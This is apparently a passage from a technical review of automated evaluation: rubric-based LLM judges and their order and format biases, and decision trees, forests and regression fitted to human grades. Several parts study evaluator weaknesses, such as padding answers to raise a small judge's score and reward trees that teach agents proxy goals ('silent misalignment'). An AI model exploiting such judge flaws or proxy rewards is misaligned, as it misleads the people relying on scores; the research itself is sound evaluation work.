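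The weighted average, which Goldfarb and colleagues use for their headline results, makes the target even easier to reach. If 10 of 100 sources are state-controlled, a judge that never flags anything has an F1 of 0.95 on the common label and 0 on the rare one. The weighted average is 0.85, which comfortably passes, while the unweighted average is 0.47. Such a judge would pass whenever fewer than about one in five items deserve the flag.

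The actual judges did much better than this, as the last column shows. Although the experts' agreement on political lean was 0.65, just under the threshold, Goldfarb and colleagues still tested a judge on it. They call the result promising and are still revising that standard. It would be more informative to compare the judge's agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with each other, using alpha on the same answers. They used alpha this way while adjusting the judge, but the published test results give only its F1.

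Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to write their own rubrics for source quality from a short description of the task. The resulting judges agreed with the experts about which sources were bad with kappas of 0.03 and 0.30, compared with 0.79 for the judge built on the experts' standards. The experts counted outlets writing outside their core competence as bad sources, but nobody had told the agents this. The comparison therefore shows that a model can't guess the experts' policy, but not how much of the gain came from the long interviews and how much from giving the model the definitions.

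### RubricsTree and the source of its gain

RubricsTree, from Zhang, Li and their colleagues at Google Research, applies written criteria to a health assistant that can read its users' lab results and data from wearable devices. It has more than 100 yes-or-no questions, arranged in a tree that runs from broad abilities down to specific checks. A panel of one doctor and eight health researchers and engineers built the tree while reviewing about 4,000 real user queries.

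For each query, a language model starts at the top of the tree and follows only the branches that seem relevant. Another call to a model then answers each selected question. Each fork divides its weight equally among its branches. If the top of the tree has two branches and one of them holds five questions, each of those questions gets 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10 of the total weight. The experts therefore influence the weights only through the shape of the tree, and a vital safety question counts for less if it shares a branch with many others.

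Zhang and colleagues compared RubricsTree with an existing judge that scores answers against general principles. Five health experts and a doctor provided the human standard. The two panels were "mostly disjoint", but the same doctor probably sat on both, since the paper describes the doctor on each in the same terms. Agreement on whole answers rose from 0.291 to 0.876, measured by the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than disagreement between raters. Agreement on individual criteria, measured by kappa, rose from 0.431 to 0.787.

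These are large gains, but the experiment doesn't identify their cause. Zhang and colleagues credit the small yes-or-no questions, but RubricsTree also differs from the older judge in its clinical content, its selection of relevant questions and its weights. The weights can't explain the rise in kappa, because kappa compares the answers before the weights are applied. The researchers tested the selection step separately and found that it matched the experts' choice of questions 81% of the time, but they don't report how well the scores agree with experts without that step.

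The most likely remaining causes are the form and the content of the questions. A stress test suggests that content matters. When the researchers gave the health assistant false data about a user, RubricsTree lowered its score in at least 97% of cases, while the older judge did so in 49% to 58%. When they removed care instructions, RubricsTree lowered its score in only 63% to 76% of cases. Both tests used yes-or-no questions, so their form can't explain this difference. The tree probably has better questions for catching false data than missing instructions.

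Specific questions may also have made the experts more consistent. Two people are more likely to agree on whether an answer mentions a high cholesterol reading than on whether it is harmful, and a judge can agree more closely with people who agree with each other. To separate these effects, researchers would have to rewrite the general principles as yes-or-no questions and, in another test, give a judge the clinical content but ask for a single overall grade.

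### What the model adds to the rules

A language model has to interpret whatever the criteria leave vague. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges' scores were closest to human raters' scores where the rubric pointed to something visible in the text, and further away where the meaning of a level depended on the raters' conventions. Raters of ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners, may read each essay against what learners typically write, but a judge that sees only the rubric and one essay can't make that comparison. The paper can't rule out other causes, such as a reluctance to give top grades. If the convention is the problem, adding it to the rubric with a few graded essays should help.

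Judges can also disagree about criteria that sound objective. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 LLM judges compare pairs of answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. Even when two judges preferred different answers overall, they agreed 86% of the time on which answer had more of a given attribute. But they agreed only 64% of the time on factual accuracy and 66% on the correctness of the final answer, where random guessing would give 50%. However clearly a criterion like "the answer is correct" is written, a judge has to know the right answer to apply it.

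The judges also gave the attributes different weights, which Cao and colleagues couldn't directly control by naming the criteria in a prompt. They had more success fitting the weights to labelled examples, a method covered under fitted models below. Suppose one router reply has a warning but is hard to follow, and another is easy to follow but has no warning. If the rubric names both criteria without assigning them points, it doesn't settle which reply is better, but a judge asked for a winner will usually pick one.

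Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, tested whether judges would follow an explicit rule for cases where criteria conflict. They told six open-weight models, with reasoning turned off, which of two answers was better on each of five criteria, so the models didn't have to assess the answers. The rule was to declare no winner if the criteria conflicted, and it banned deciding by a majority of the criteria. The models were correct in every case without a conflict, but picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. Some picks changed when the two answers swapped labels, and all 577 that didn't change followed the banned majority rule.

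With reasoning turned on, a partly different group of models broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements. But reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the rubric omits. GPT-6.1-sol failed to state the assumption behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 conflicts when given real text and a rubric with no rule for conflicts. In the router rubric, the points settle these conflicts openly, and code adds them up. This is a good reason not to have the model compute the final sum.

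*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also raises the possibility that a judge may respond to the criterion and partly ignore the work. A probe given only the rubric text from HealthBench and another benchmark still picked up a signal that correlated with the judges' verdicts. But even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criteria, because answers fail some criteria more often than others. The paper says its results are consistent with such a shortcut but don't identify the cause.

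### Order and format

Many rubrics ask for a score from 1 to 5 and describe each level. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found that the order of these descriptions affects the score, though it shouldn't. They rotated the list so that every score appeared equally often in every position, so an unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. When scoring news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B had almost none.

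When a judge scores several criteria in one prompt, moving a criterion up or down the list can also change its average score, by as much as 0.8 points on the five-point scale. Xu and colleagues also compared the usual order of score levels with an average over ten orders. The judge's top choice among four candidate answers differed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. The range was 21% to 38% even for GPT-OSS-120B, so many of these changes probably come from near-ties rather than a steady preference for one position.

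Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, left the descriptions alone and reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. They converted the reversed scores back and checked how often they matched the originals. Because a judge doesn't always repeat its own scores, they also ran the original rubric twice and subtracted:

effect of reversal = (agreement between two identical runs) − (agreement after reversal)

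On the news summaries, Gemma-4-31B repeated its own score 98% of the time but matched it only 81% of the time after the reversal, an effect of 17 percentage points. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 86% and 82%, an effect of 4 points. Agreement after the reversal would not have shown this difference on its own, because it was almost the same for both models. On a ten-point scale, however, GPT-5.4's effect was 15.5 points. The effect was positive in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark.

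Other criteria in the prompt can also change a verdict. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared asking about each criterion in a separate call with asking about all of them at once, which takes fewer calls. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways for 89% of criteria, but only 36% of answers had identical verdicts on every criterion. If each answer had ten criteria and verdicts changed independently, we'd expect about 31% of answers (0.89¹⁰) to have identical verdicts, so the changes seem to be scattered over many criteria rather than concentrated in a few bad ones.

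Researchers have tried several remedies:

| Remedy | Measured result |
| --- | --- |
| Tell the judge to ignore the order of the options | Position preference almost unchanged (99% of its original size) |
| Add worked examples for both ends of the scale | Position preference reduced to 66% of its original size |
| Average over three different orders | 70% of the gain in agreement with people that ten orders give |
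| Run the same order ten times | 8% of that gain |
| Average the normal and reversed scales | Better agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons, usually by a small amount |
| Train the judge to match its own one-at-a-time verdicts | Identical verdicts up from 22% to 59% of answers for Qwen3-8B on science questions, but no gain for Qwen3-32B on HealthBench |

The first four results are from Xu and colleagues, the fifth from Kim and colleagues, and the last from the study of separate and joint questions. Averaging works because different orders shift the scores in different directions, while repeating the same order mostly repeats the same error. However, using three orders takes three times as much computation as using one, and averaging noticeably improved agreement with people mainly for judges that had a strong initial bias.

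Another option is to train a model specifically to judge. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to follow rubrics, then to ignore the answers' order, length and formatting, and finally to give consistent verdicts whether it scored answers separately or compared them. Its agreement with human labels rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. Without the training on order, length and formatting, it still reached 75.7%, so most of the improvement came from elsewhere.

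### How transparent written criteria are

People can read written criteria and dispute them, as they can with rules that a program checks. A support manager can see that the router reply got no points for a warning, and object if four points seem too many. Customers or regulators could do the same if the company published its rubric.

Reading the rubric isn't enough to work out the score. Anyone can check a 100-word limit by counting, but to find out whether a reply counts as easy to follow, they have to run the model, and another model may give a different answer. The judge's written explanation can help people spot obvious mistakes, but the same model generates it, and it may not describe what produced the verdict. If the company switches to a newer model, its standard may change without any change to the published rubric.

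Some of the policy may also be set outside the criteria. One of the prompts for RubricsTree tells the judge to approach every response "as if it contains a dangerous omission". That instruction could make the judge stricter on every question, and someone who read only the criteria would not know about it.

With written criteria, readers can therefore see the stated policy, and how the points are added up if code does it, but not how the judge interprets each criterion. Judging whether a beginner could follow a reply takes much more interpretation than checking whether the reply warns about deleted settings, which a person can verify in seconds. Developers can measure this difference by having people answer the same questions on a sample of replies and reporting their agreement with the judge separately for each question. A single overall figure could hide a question on which the judge and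 people hardly agree.

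## Decision trees fitted to human assessments

Experts who can't state their rules can usually still grade examples. A fitting procedure can use those grades to build a decision tree whose questions anyone can follow by hand. The procedure determines the questions and their order, but people still have to choose what to measure.

### Learning a tree from grades

Fitting a decision tree starts with a table that has one row for each piece of work. The last column holds the grade a person gave the work, and the other columns hold its features. If people compared pairs of responses instead of grading each one, each row is a pair. The features are then differences, such as how much longer the first response is than the second, and the last column records which response was preferred.

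Take 100 pairs, of which the first response won 50. With no other information, the best prediction is that the first response has a 0.5 probability of winning. Log-loss measures how far the predictions are from the results:

log-loss = −Σ [y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the predicted probability that the first response wins, and y is 1 if it won and 0 if it didn't. A confident prediction has a small loss when it's right and a large loss when it's wrong. At p = 0.5 the loss is ln 2, or 0.693, for every pair, so the total for the 100 pairs is 69.3.

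The procedure now looks for the yes-or-no question that lowers this number the most. One candidate is whether the first response has the higher helpfulness rating. Suppose the answer is yes for 50 pairs, of which the first response won 40, and no for the other 50, of which it won 10. The predictions become 0.8 and 0.2. Among the yes pairs, the 40 wins cost 0.223 each and the 10 losses cost 1.609 each, which adds up to 25.0. The no pairs cost the same. Asking whether the first response is longer also makes two groups of 50, but the split is much less useful:

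| Question | First response's wins if yes | First response's wins if no | Log-loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No question | – | – | 69.3 |
| Is it more helpful? | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50.0 |
| Is it longer? | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 67.3 |

The tree's first question, called its root, is therefore about helpfulness. In practice, the procedure also tries many thresholds for each feature, such as the first response being more helpful by at least one point or by at least two.

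The procedure then repeats the search separately within each group. Suppose the best next question for the 50 yes pairs is whether the first response is also more correct. The first response won 28 of the 30 pairs where it was more correct and 12 of the other 20, so splitting on this question reduces the loss for this branch from 25.0 to 20.8. If the procedure stops there, these two groups are leaves. When a new pair reaches one of them, the tree outputs the share of that leaf's pairs that the first response won, 0.93 or 0.60.

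A tree that kept splitting until every leaf held one pair would have a log-loss of zero on these 100 pairs, but only because it had memorised them. Developers therefore try several depths (the largest number of questions on any path) and keep the tree that predicts best on held-out pairs.

The search picks the tree's questions one at a time, based on how well each separates wins from losses by itself. Suppose people prefer long answers to complicated questions and short answers to simple ones, and the data contain equal numbers of each. Neither length nor complexity predicts the results alone, so the search may use neither, although together they would predict the results very well.

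### RED and the grading of translations

Akiba, Imamura and Sumita built RED, an early evaluator of this kind, to rank translated travel conversations as human raters would (*Using Multiple Edit Distances to Automatically Rank Machine Translation Output*, 2001). Raters at their Japanese laboratory, ATR, gave each translated sentence one of four ranks: A for perfect, B for easy to understand with a minor flaw, C for understandable with effort and D for nonsense.

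RED's features are edit distances. An edit distance is the number of words one has to insert, delete or replace to turn the machine's translation into a reference translation, which is a correct translation by a human. RED computes sixteen versions, one for each combination of four yes-or-no choices: whether swapping two words counts as a single edit, whether words with related meanings match, whether to count only content words, and whether to count only keywords that the references share. Each version uses the distance to the closest reference.

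One example is the sentence "They are a couple coming to Spain for sightseeing." The machine translated it into Japanese with a wrong particle, so it meant roughly "coming to Spain of sightseeing". The translation's plain distance to the closest of three references is 2. The distance is 1 if related words count as matches, and 0 if only content words count, because a particle isn't a content word. The content-word distance would not reflect this mistake, though it would reflect a wrong noun.

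No single distance worked well for every rank. Of four designs the researchers compared, the plain distance was the best at recognising ranks A and D but the worst at recognising C. A tree can avoid this problem by using one distance to identify the perfect translations and another to separate C from D.

For training, three people ranked 343 translated sentences, and each sentence got the majority rank, or the middle one if all three differed. On the sentences used for fitting, the tree was much more accurate than methods that used one distance. But on held-out sentences, the tree with all sixteen distances sometimes did worse than always guessing A, the most common rank. Trees that used only some of the distances almost always did better than that guess, but the researchers did not establish how to find the best subset. With sixteen closely related distances and only 343 sentences, a tree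 can easily be fitted to noise.

Akiba, Sumita and colleagues then tested RED against BLEU, a formula that many translation researchers had begun to use, in *Experimental Comparison of MT Evaluation Methods* (2003). BLEU counts how many of a translation's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences also appear in the reference translations, and penalises translations that are too short. It needs reference translations but no training on human ratings.

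The test used 345 pairs of Japanese and English sentences and eighteen translation systems, nine in each direction. Nine translators per direction ranked every translation, and the median of their ranks served as the human standard. For each of the 36 possible pairs of systems in each direction, the researchers tested whether one system was significantly better, first using the human ranks and then using the scores from RED and BLEU. The table shows how often each evaluator's scores gave the same result as the human ranks. It gives ranges because the researchers varied the number of reference translations.

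| Direction | RED | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English to Japanese | 88.9% to 94.4% | 30.6% |
| Japanese to English | 91.7% to 97.2% | 55.6% to 66.7% |

For English to Japanese, BLEU agreed with people on only 11 of the 36 pairs, and in ten of those neither BLEU nor the human ratings showed a significant difference. People did find a significant difference in at least 23 pairs, and BLEU agreed with them on only one of these. Akiba and colleagues explain that a wrong Japanese particle breaks up the two-word sequences around it even if all the content words are right, so BLEU penalises such mistakes more than people do.

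RED also had a large advantage because it was trained on ratings of the same systems it graded. Each system had its own tree, fitted to human ranks of the system's translations for nine tenths of the sentences. The tree was then used to grade that system's translations of the remaining tenth.

RED could therefore have compared the systems correctly without judging sentences well. Suppose people gave one system mostly As and another mostly Cs. If each system's tree ignored the edit distances and always output that system's most common rank, the two systems would still end up in the right order. The experiment doesn't show how much of RED's success came from this effect. A better test would fit one tree to eight of the systems and use it to grade the ninth.

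The results do support a more modest use that Akiba and colleagues recommend, in which people rate a reasonable sample of a system's output and a tree fitted to their ratings grades the rest. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the ratings cost. BLEU costs almost nothing, and it did better when used to compare three versions of the same system. For some systems and sets of references, its results matched people's judgments on all three comparisons, though three comparisons are very few.

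### Trees fitted to preferences

In January 2025 Min Li used decision trees to compare what people and language models reward in a chatbot's response. Li took about 2,400 pairs of responses from HelpSteer2, a public collection in which people rated each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The features were the differences between the two responses' ratings on each of these five qualities.

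Li applied policy capturing to models as well as people, fitting one tree to people's choices between the responses and others to the choices of individual language models. Each model judged every pair twice, once in each order, and Li counted a changed verdict as no clear preference. Of the 34 models, 13 gave the same verdict in both orders less than half the time, and Li dropped those that did so less than 20% of the time. A depth of three questions worked well on held-out data for people and most models, so Li used it for every tree.

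The tree fitted to human assessments splits first on helpfulness, then correctness, then coherence. The tree for GPT-4o is almost the same, but the one for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, splits first on verbosity. Li also refitted every tree 100 times on reshuffled data and averaged how much each feature contributed. The averages showed the same pattern, with models that usually agreed with people relying mainly on helpfulness and the small Llama models relying on verbosity.

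The finding about Llama suggests that padding an answer could raise its score when that model is the judge. But the model may be responding to something that goes along with detail, such as a confident tone, which nobody rated, rather than to length itself.

The tree for human assessments splits first on helpfulness, which HelpSteer2 defines as the overall helpfulness of the response. Because that rating is already a judgment of the whole response, the split shows little more than that people prefer the responses they consider better. Leaving helpfulness out of the features would probably make the tree less accurate, but it would show how people trade correctness against coherence and detail.

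#### The reward model and its benchmark

Li also turned the tree into a reward model. New responses have no human ratings, so a neural network has to predict them. Li retrained the last layer of an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, to predict the five HelpSteer2 ratings. A tree of depth 3 then converts the differences between two responses' predicted ratings into a probability that people would prefer the first.

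Li tested the result on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the right response in a pair, and did the same with a smaller model:

| Model size | Original reward model | Retrained, with a tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 billion parameters | 94.3 | 95.4 |
| 8 billion parameters | 93.1 | 94.5 |

The larger model ranked first on the benchmark at the time. Its network had also learned from new ratings, and this retraining may well account for most of the gain, because the tree can use only what the five predicted ratings contain. Li reports no score for the retrained network without a tree. A simpler method would be to pick the response with the higher predicted helpfulness. The tree starts with the same feature, so the two methods would probably agree on most pairs.

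The predicted ratings also limit what the tree can explain. Its root separates responses whose predicted helpfulness differs by as little as 0.03 points. A reader can see that a response lost because its predicted helpfulness was slightly lower, but the tree doesn't show why the 27-billion-parameter network made that prediction.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) calls RewardBench no longer relevant and suggests a benchmark called RM-Bench as a replacement. One reason is that top scores left so little room for improvement. Another is that GPT-4 had decided which response was right for some prompts in the Chat Hard category, which favours reward models that learned from GPT-4's preferences. Li's larger model gained the most in this category, from 89.9 to 91.4.

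*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor, built mostly from prompts that had never been published. In most of its tasks, a model has to pick the one right response from four, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Li's base model scored 94.3 on the old benchmark and 75.3 on this one. The old and new scores matched less closely for other developers' models than for the reward models Malik and colleagues trained themselves, which they take as a possible sign that developers had tuned their models to the first version. A gain of 1.1 points near the top of that version is therefore weak evidence of a better evaluator. RewardBench 2 was still in use in June 2026, when *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tested LLM judges on it.

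### Finding out why two scores differ

Developers can also use a tree to check an evaluator that isn't a tree itself. Williamson, Bejar and Sax (2004), in *Automated Tools for Subject Matter Expert Evaluation of Automated Scoring*, fitted trees to find which elements of a complex solution contributed to differences between automated and human scores. For this use, the last column of the table holds the difference between the two scores, or just whether they differed, instead of a grade.

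Suppose a program and human graders score 1,000 building plans and disagree on 100 of them. A decision tree shows that they disagree on 45 of the 60 plans with a sloping car park, but on only 55 of the other 940. Experts can then open a few of the 60 plans to see whether the program's rule for slopes is wrong or the graders overlooked something.

Williamson and colleagues also tried using trees to choose which solutions people should review. In the example, reviewing the 60 plans with sloping car parks would uncover 45 of the 100 disagreements, compared with about six in a random 60. The same tree could flag new plans before anyone has graded them by hand.

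The researchers called these tools promising but unproven. Still, a single tree seems better suited to directing experts to features than to final grading. If it picks the wrong feature, experts lose some time looking at plans, but no candidate gets a wrong score.

### Trees that learn from raw data

In the examples so far, people chose the features: edit distances, ratings or parts of a building plan. Researchers in reinforcement learning have tried to avoid choosing features by hand. They train a program, called an agent, to get a high score by trial and error from a reward function, which is an automated evaluator of behaviour. If the reward function is a tree, people can inspect it before an agent trains on it.

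Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, fitted such trees to comparisons between pairs of recorded attempts at a task. The questions use the simulator's variables, such as the distance to a goal. Each experiment used about 600 comparisons, or roughly an hour of human time, and in one experiment 62 people supplied them. To limit a tree's size, the method grows a large tree, prunes it, and keeps the version with the lowest sum of its loss and a penalty for each leaf.

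Agents trained using people's comparisons learned to land a spacecraft and balance a pendulum, but failed at two other tasks. In one of these, the agent had to drive a car to a goal but sometimes drove back and forth without approaching it. The reason was visible in the tree, whose first questions rewarded being close to the goal, but whose later ones penalised leaving a narrow horizontal corridor and rewarded facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, and in most successful recordings it had driven straight ahead. The tree had therefore learned a proxy, since staying in the corridor was correlated with success but did not cause it.

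Questions about single variables don't work well for images, where no one pixel means much. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, therefore let the tree learn its own questions from all the inputs at once. An ordinary tree sends each input either left or right. Theirs, a differentiable decision tree, sends it left with a probability:

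p = σ(β(w · x + b))

Here x is the input, such as an image's pixel values, and w and b are numbers learned in training. The function σ converts any number into a probability, and β controls how sharply that probability moves between 0 and 1. Because p changes smoothly with w and b, the procedure can adjust all the questions together in small steps, as in training a neural network.

The soft reward from this tree is the average value of all the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each one. The hard reward is the value of the most likely leaf, so, unlike the soft reward, it comes from a single path that a person can follow. For example, suppose a tree with one question sends an input left with probability 0.7, and the left leaf is worth 1 and the right leaf 0. The soft reward is then 0.7 and the hard reward is 1.

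Kalra and Brown first tried a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright without running off its track. A program supplied the preferences in place of people. The resulting tree split almost entirely on the pole's angle and had no clear rule about the cart's position. In the training data, the pole usually fell long before the cart reached the end of the track, so position hardly mattered. Agents trained on the hard reward still scored a perfect 200 from the usual starting position. When the cart started near the end of the track, they averaged 8, compared with 172 for agents trained on the true reward.

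A neural network trained on the same preferences had the same fault, but the researchers had to train an agent and test it in unusual conditions to discover this. With the tree, they could see the fault beforehand. They call such a fault silent misalignment because it doesn't show in an agent's normal results.

The method worked less well on two Atari video games. In Breakout, the best trees led to a typical score of 29, compared with 49 for a neural network. In Beam Rider, the scores were 95 and 255. The best trees in both games used soft rewards, which don't follow a single path through the tree that a person could read. Even a tree four questions deep, which Kalra and Brown used to recognise handwritten digits, was hard to interpret.

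### Coarse grades, changing questions and missing features

A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, so it can give at most eight different scores. That is enough to decide whether a support reply passes, but if a teacher used it to rank 500 essays, an average of more than 60 would tie at each score. Thresholds also create sudden jumps in the score. If a tree splits on whether an essay has more than 300 words, one extra word can change the grade.

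Trees that compare two responses can also make contradictory predictions when the responses are swapped. Suppose the root tests whether the first response is at least 0.03 points more helpful than the second. Two responses that are equal on every feature fail this test and reach the same leaf in either order. If that leaf gives the first response a 0.4 probability of winning, the tree predicts that whichever response comes first will lose. Developers can fix this by running the tree in both orders and averaging each response's probability of winning.

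A more serious problem is that a small change in the data can produce quite a different tree. In the worked example, helpfulness split the pairs into groups with 40 and 10 wins, for a log-loss of 50.0. Suppose correctness had split them into groups with 39 and 11 wins, for a log-loss of 52.7. Helpfulness would be the root because its log-loss is lower. Suppose also that in two of the 100 pairs, one response was more helpful and the other more correct, and the more helpful response won both times. If a second rater reverses those two verdicts, the two features swap win counts. Correctness then becomes the root, and every question below it may change too.

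The two trees would give similar predictions for most pairs, so the instability matters more for explanation than for scoring. Someone who read only the first tree might conclude that people care more about helpfulness than correctness, when two verdicts out of 100 decided the order. Li's 100 refits are a sensible precaution, and Bewley and Lecue say they chose their method partly because its trees changed less than those of the other methods they tried when the data changed slightly.

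Finally, a tree can use only the features that someone measured. Even if staff had graded 50,000 old replies instead of 500, the support team's tree would still fail to detect the missing warning in the router reply. Adding features helps only if there are enough graded examples to determine which ones matter, as the trouble with RED's sixteen distances showed.

### Forests and boosted trees

The usual remedy for coarse and unstable trees is to use many of them. A random forest fits each tree to a different random sample of the graded examples and averages their outputs. Because the trees split the examples in different places, the average can take many more values than any one tree's output. Changing two verdicts may alter a few trees but will rarely move the average much.

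Boosting builds trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors that remain. If a teacher gave an essay 5 points and the trees so far predict 3.8, the next tree is fitted to the missing 1.2. Repeating this hundreds of times can pick up small effects that a single tree would miss. But too many rounds will fit the noise, so developers again use held-out data to decide when to stop.

Both methods usually predict better than one tree, but neither gives a path that a person could follow. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, used forests of 100 trees, each up to ten questions deep, so one score could depend on as many as 1,000 answers. They instead calculated how much each feature moved the forest's predictions on average. Such importance values show which features matter overall but not the thresholds at which they matter, and in this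 case they don't show the direction of the effect either.

Hemenway and Wolfe fitted forests of decision trees to the scores of neural networks trained to mark school essays, to find out what raised those scores. They used about 12,700 essays for each of three writing tasks, with each essay described by 61 features. On held-out essays, the forests reproduced 81% to 95% of the variation in the networks' scores. A simpler method, which averaged the features within six groups and used a weighted sum of the averages, reproduced only 33% to 57%. Part of this difference may come from averaging the features. They didn't test a single tree, so their results don't show how much better a forest is.

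The networks graded each essay separately for expression and for conventions (grammar, punctuation and usage). For both scores, the most important feature was cohesion strength, and response completeness also ranked high. Features that a researcher had matched to the conventions rubric accounted for only 12% to 18% of the total importance of the top 15 features for conventions. The corresponding share for expression was 90% to 95%.

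The networks may have learned to reward generally good essays, which tend to have good grammar, rather than grammar itself. But Hemenway and Wolfe point out that their grammar features were crude, so a network could respond to mistakes that none of the features measured. The list of matching features may also have been incomplete. Better measures of grammar would help settle the question.

Feature names can also mislead. "Response completeness" in this study is the number of sentences, capped at five, and "cohesion strength" also depends partly on the number of sentences. A feature labelled as average word frequency was calculated from word length. Someone who read only the labels could easily think that the networks rewarded well-connected arguments, when some of the effect may come from the amount of text.

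Other evaluators fit forests or boosted trees directly to human scores. Verleger (2014), in *Using Natural Language Processing Tools to Classify Student Responses*, fitted forests and similar groups of trees to experts' scores for engineering students' written solutions. The fitted models matched the expert's score for 60% to 85% of solutions, depending on which of 11 rubric items they were scoring. *MetaMetrics* (2024) uses boosted trees to combine existing automatic measures of translations, summaries and other texts so that the result matches human preferences. This is close to RED's approach, but the features are whole evaluators instead of edit distances.

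Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, use boosted trees to decide which LLM judges to trust. They had ten judges score the same texts as human experts, and labelled each judge's score as good if it came close enough to the experts' score. For each judge, boosted trees then learned to predict the probability of a good score from features such as the text's length, readability and topic. For a new text, the system picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores s, using the reliabilities r as weights:

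score = Σ (rᵢ × sᵢ) / Σ rᵢ

If two judges with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 give scores of 4 and 2, the weighted average is (3.6 + 1.2) / 1.5 = 3.2, which is slightly closer to the more reliable judge's score than the plain average of 3 is.

One test was whether answers stayed faithful to their source documents. The system's rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.68 with the experts', compared with 0.65 for a fixed weighted sum of all ten judges, 0.63 for the best single judge and 0.58 for a plain average. The advantage over the weighted sum is small, but the system came first on average in all six combinations of task and quality tested. When the researchers trained it on some subject areas and tested it on others, only part of what it learned carried over. A company using it on a new kind of document would therefore need new expert scores.

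In this system, language models judge the quality of the answers, and the trees help choose which model to use. For example, the trees have learned that Gemini 2.0 Flash is unreliable on long answers, so the system rarely picks it for them. It often gave full marks to claims in those answers that the sources didn't support.

Many recent systems also give trees features that people can't interpret. The essay scorer in *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026) combines hand-made measurements with embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a neural network produces to represent a text's meaning. Even a single short tree would be hard to understand if it split essays by whether the 212th number in such a list was above 0.3.

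## Weighted criteria fitted to human ratings

A weighted sum lets every feature raise or lower the score by its own amount, so it can distinguish essays that a small decision tree would give the same score. Project Essay Grade worked this way in the 1960s. According to Clauser, Margolis and Clauser in Drasgow, this was still the most widely used way to score essays by computer in 2016.

### From ratings to a formula

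Policy capturing by regression starts with experts rating a sample of the work. Developers then describe each piece of work in numbers. Some features are counts, such as the number of useful treatments a doctor ordered. Others are 1 or 0 for yes or no, or levels such as 0, 1 and 2 for an ineffective, adequate or ideal antibiotic. With three features, the formula is

predicted rating = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

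Each x is a feature, each b beside it is a weight, and b₀ is a starting value. Linear regression finds the values of b with the smallest total squared error over the sample:

Σ (expert's rating − predicted rating)²

The formula can then score all the work that the experts never saw.

Suppose doctors rate 200 examinees' logs from the earlier pneumonia simulation on a scale of 1 to 9, and regression produces the weights below. A new examinee ordered five useful tests and treatments and a prompt x-ray, but also did something risky.

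| Feature | Weight | Examinee | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting value | – | – | 2.0 |
| Useful tests and treatments | 0.6 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Chest x-ray in the first 2 hours | 1.5 | 1 (yes) | 1.5 |
| Risky actions | −1.2 | 1 | −1.2 |
| Predicted rating | | | 5.3 |

The 1.5-point weight for a prompt x-ray comes from the ratings rather than from a doctor's choice of number. It is the estimated difference in ratings between examinees who ordered an x-ray in time and those who didn't, when the other two features are equal.

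The method can work even when experts can't state their rules, because the doctors only have to recognise good care when they see it, and regression estimates their priorities from their ratings. Regression also reduces the effect of occasional lapses. If a tired doctor marks one log too harshly, the weights shift slightly, but the formula still applies the same weights to everyone. Clauser, Margolis and Clauser report that scores from such formulas usually correlate with a human judge's scores a little better than another single judge's scores do.

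In an early test with seven simulated patients, *Scoring a Performance-Based Assessment by Modeling the Judgments of Experts* (Clauser, Subhiyah and colleagues, 1995) fitted a formula to doctors' ratings of a sample of performances. The formula's scores matched the ratings much better than the unadjusted raw scores did. Its pass/fail decisions agreed with those of an independent committee of experts as closely as decisions based on the doctors' ratings did.

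Researchers can also check the method where they know the graders' policy. *Autorubric* (2026) fitted weights to teaching assistants' total marks for students' answers, using only which criteria the assistants had ticked. On three of four questions, the fitted weights were close to the rubric's 1 or 2 points per criterion and explained at least 98% of the variation in marks. On the fourth, they explained only 54%, because the assistants had given 13 correct answers full marks without ticking any criteria. A low figure like this suggests that the experts are responding to something outside the listed features, or combining the features in some way other than adding them up.

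### How much the weights matter

About a century ago Henry Wallace, later US vice president, suggested judging the quality of corn with a formula instead of an expert. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl showed that regression formulas could outperform clinicians at diagnosis. Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* summarises the research that followed, which found that a statistical formula with optimal weights beats clinical intuition at predicting a numerical outcome, such as a graduate student's grades, from numerical information.

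Meehl's finding comes from research on prediction, where there was an outcome to check against, such as the grades a student later got. An essay has no such outcome, so the ratings are used both to fit the formula and to test it. The finding therefore doesn't quite show that a formula fitted to essay ratings is better than the raters. But with essays too, people are often good at knowing which features matter and worse at combining them consistently.

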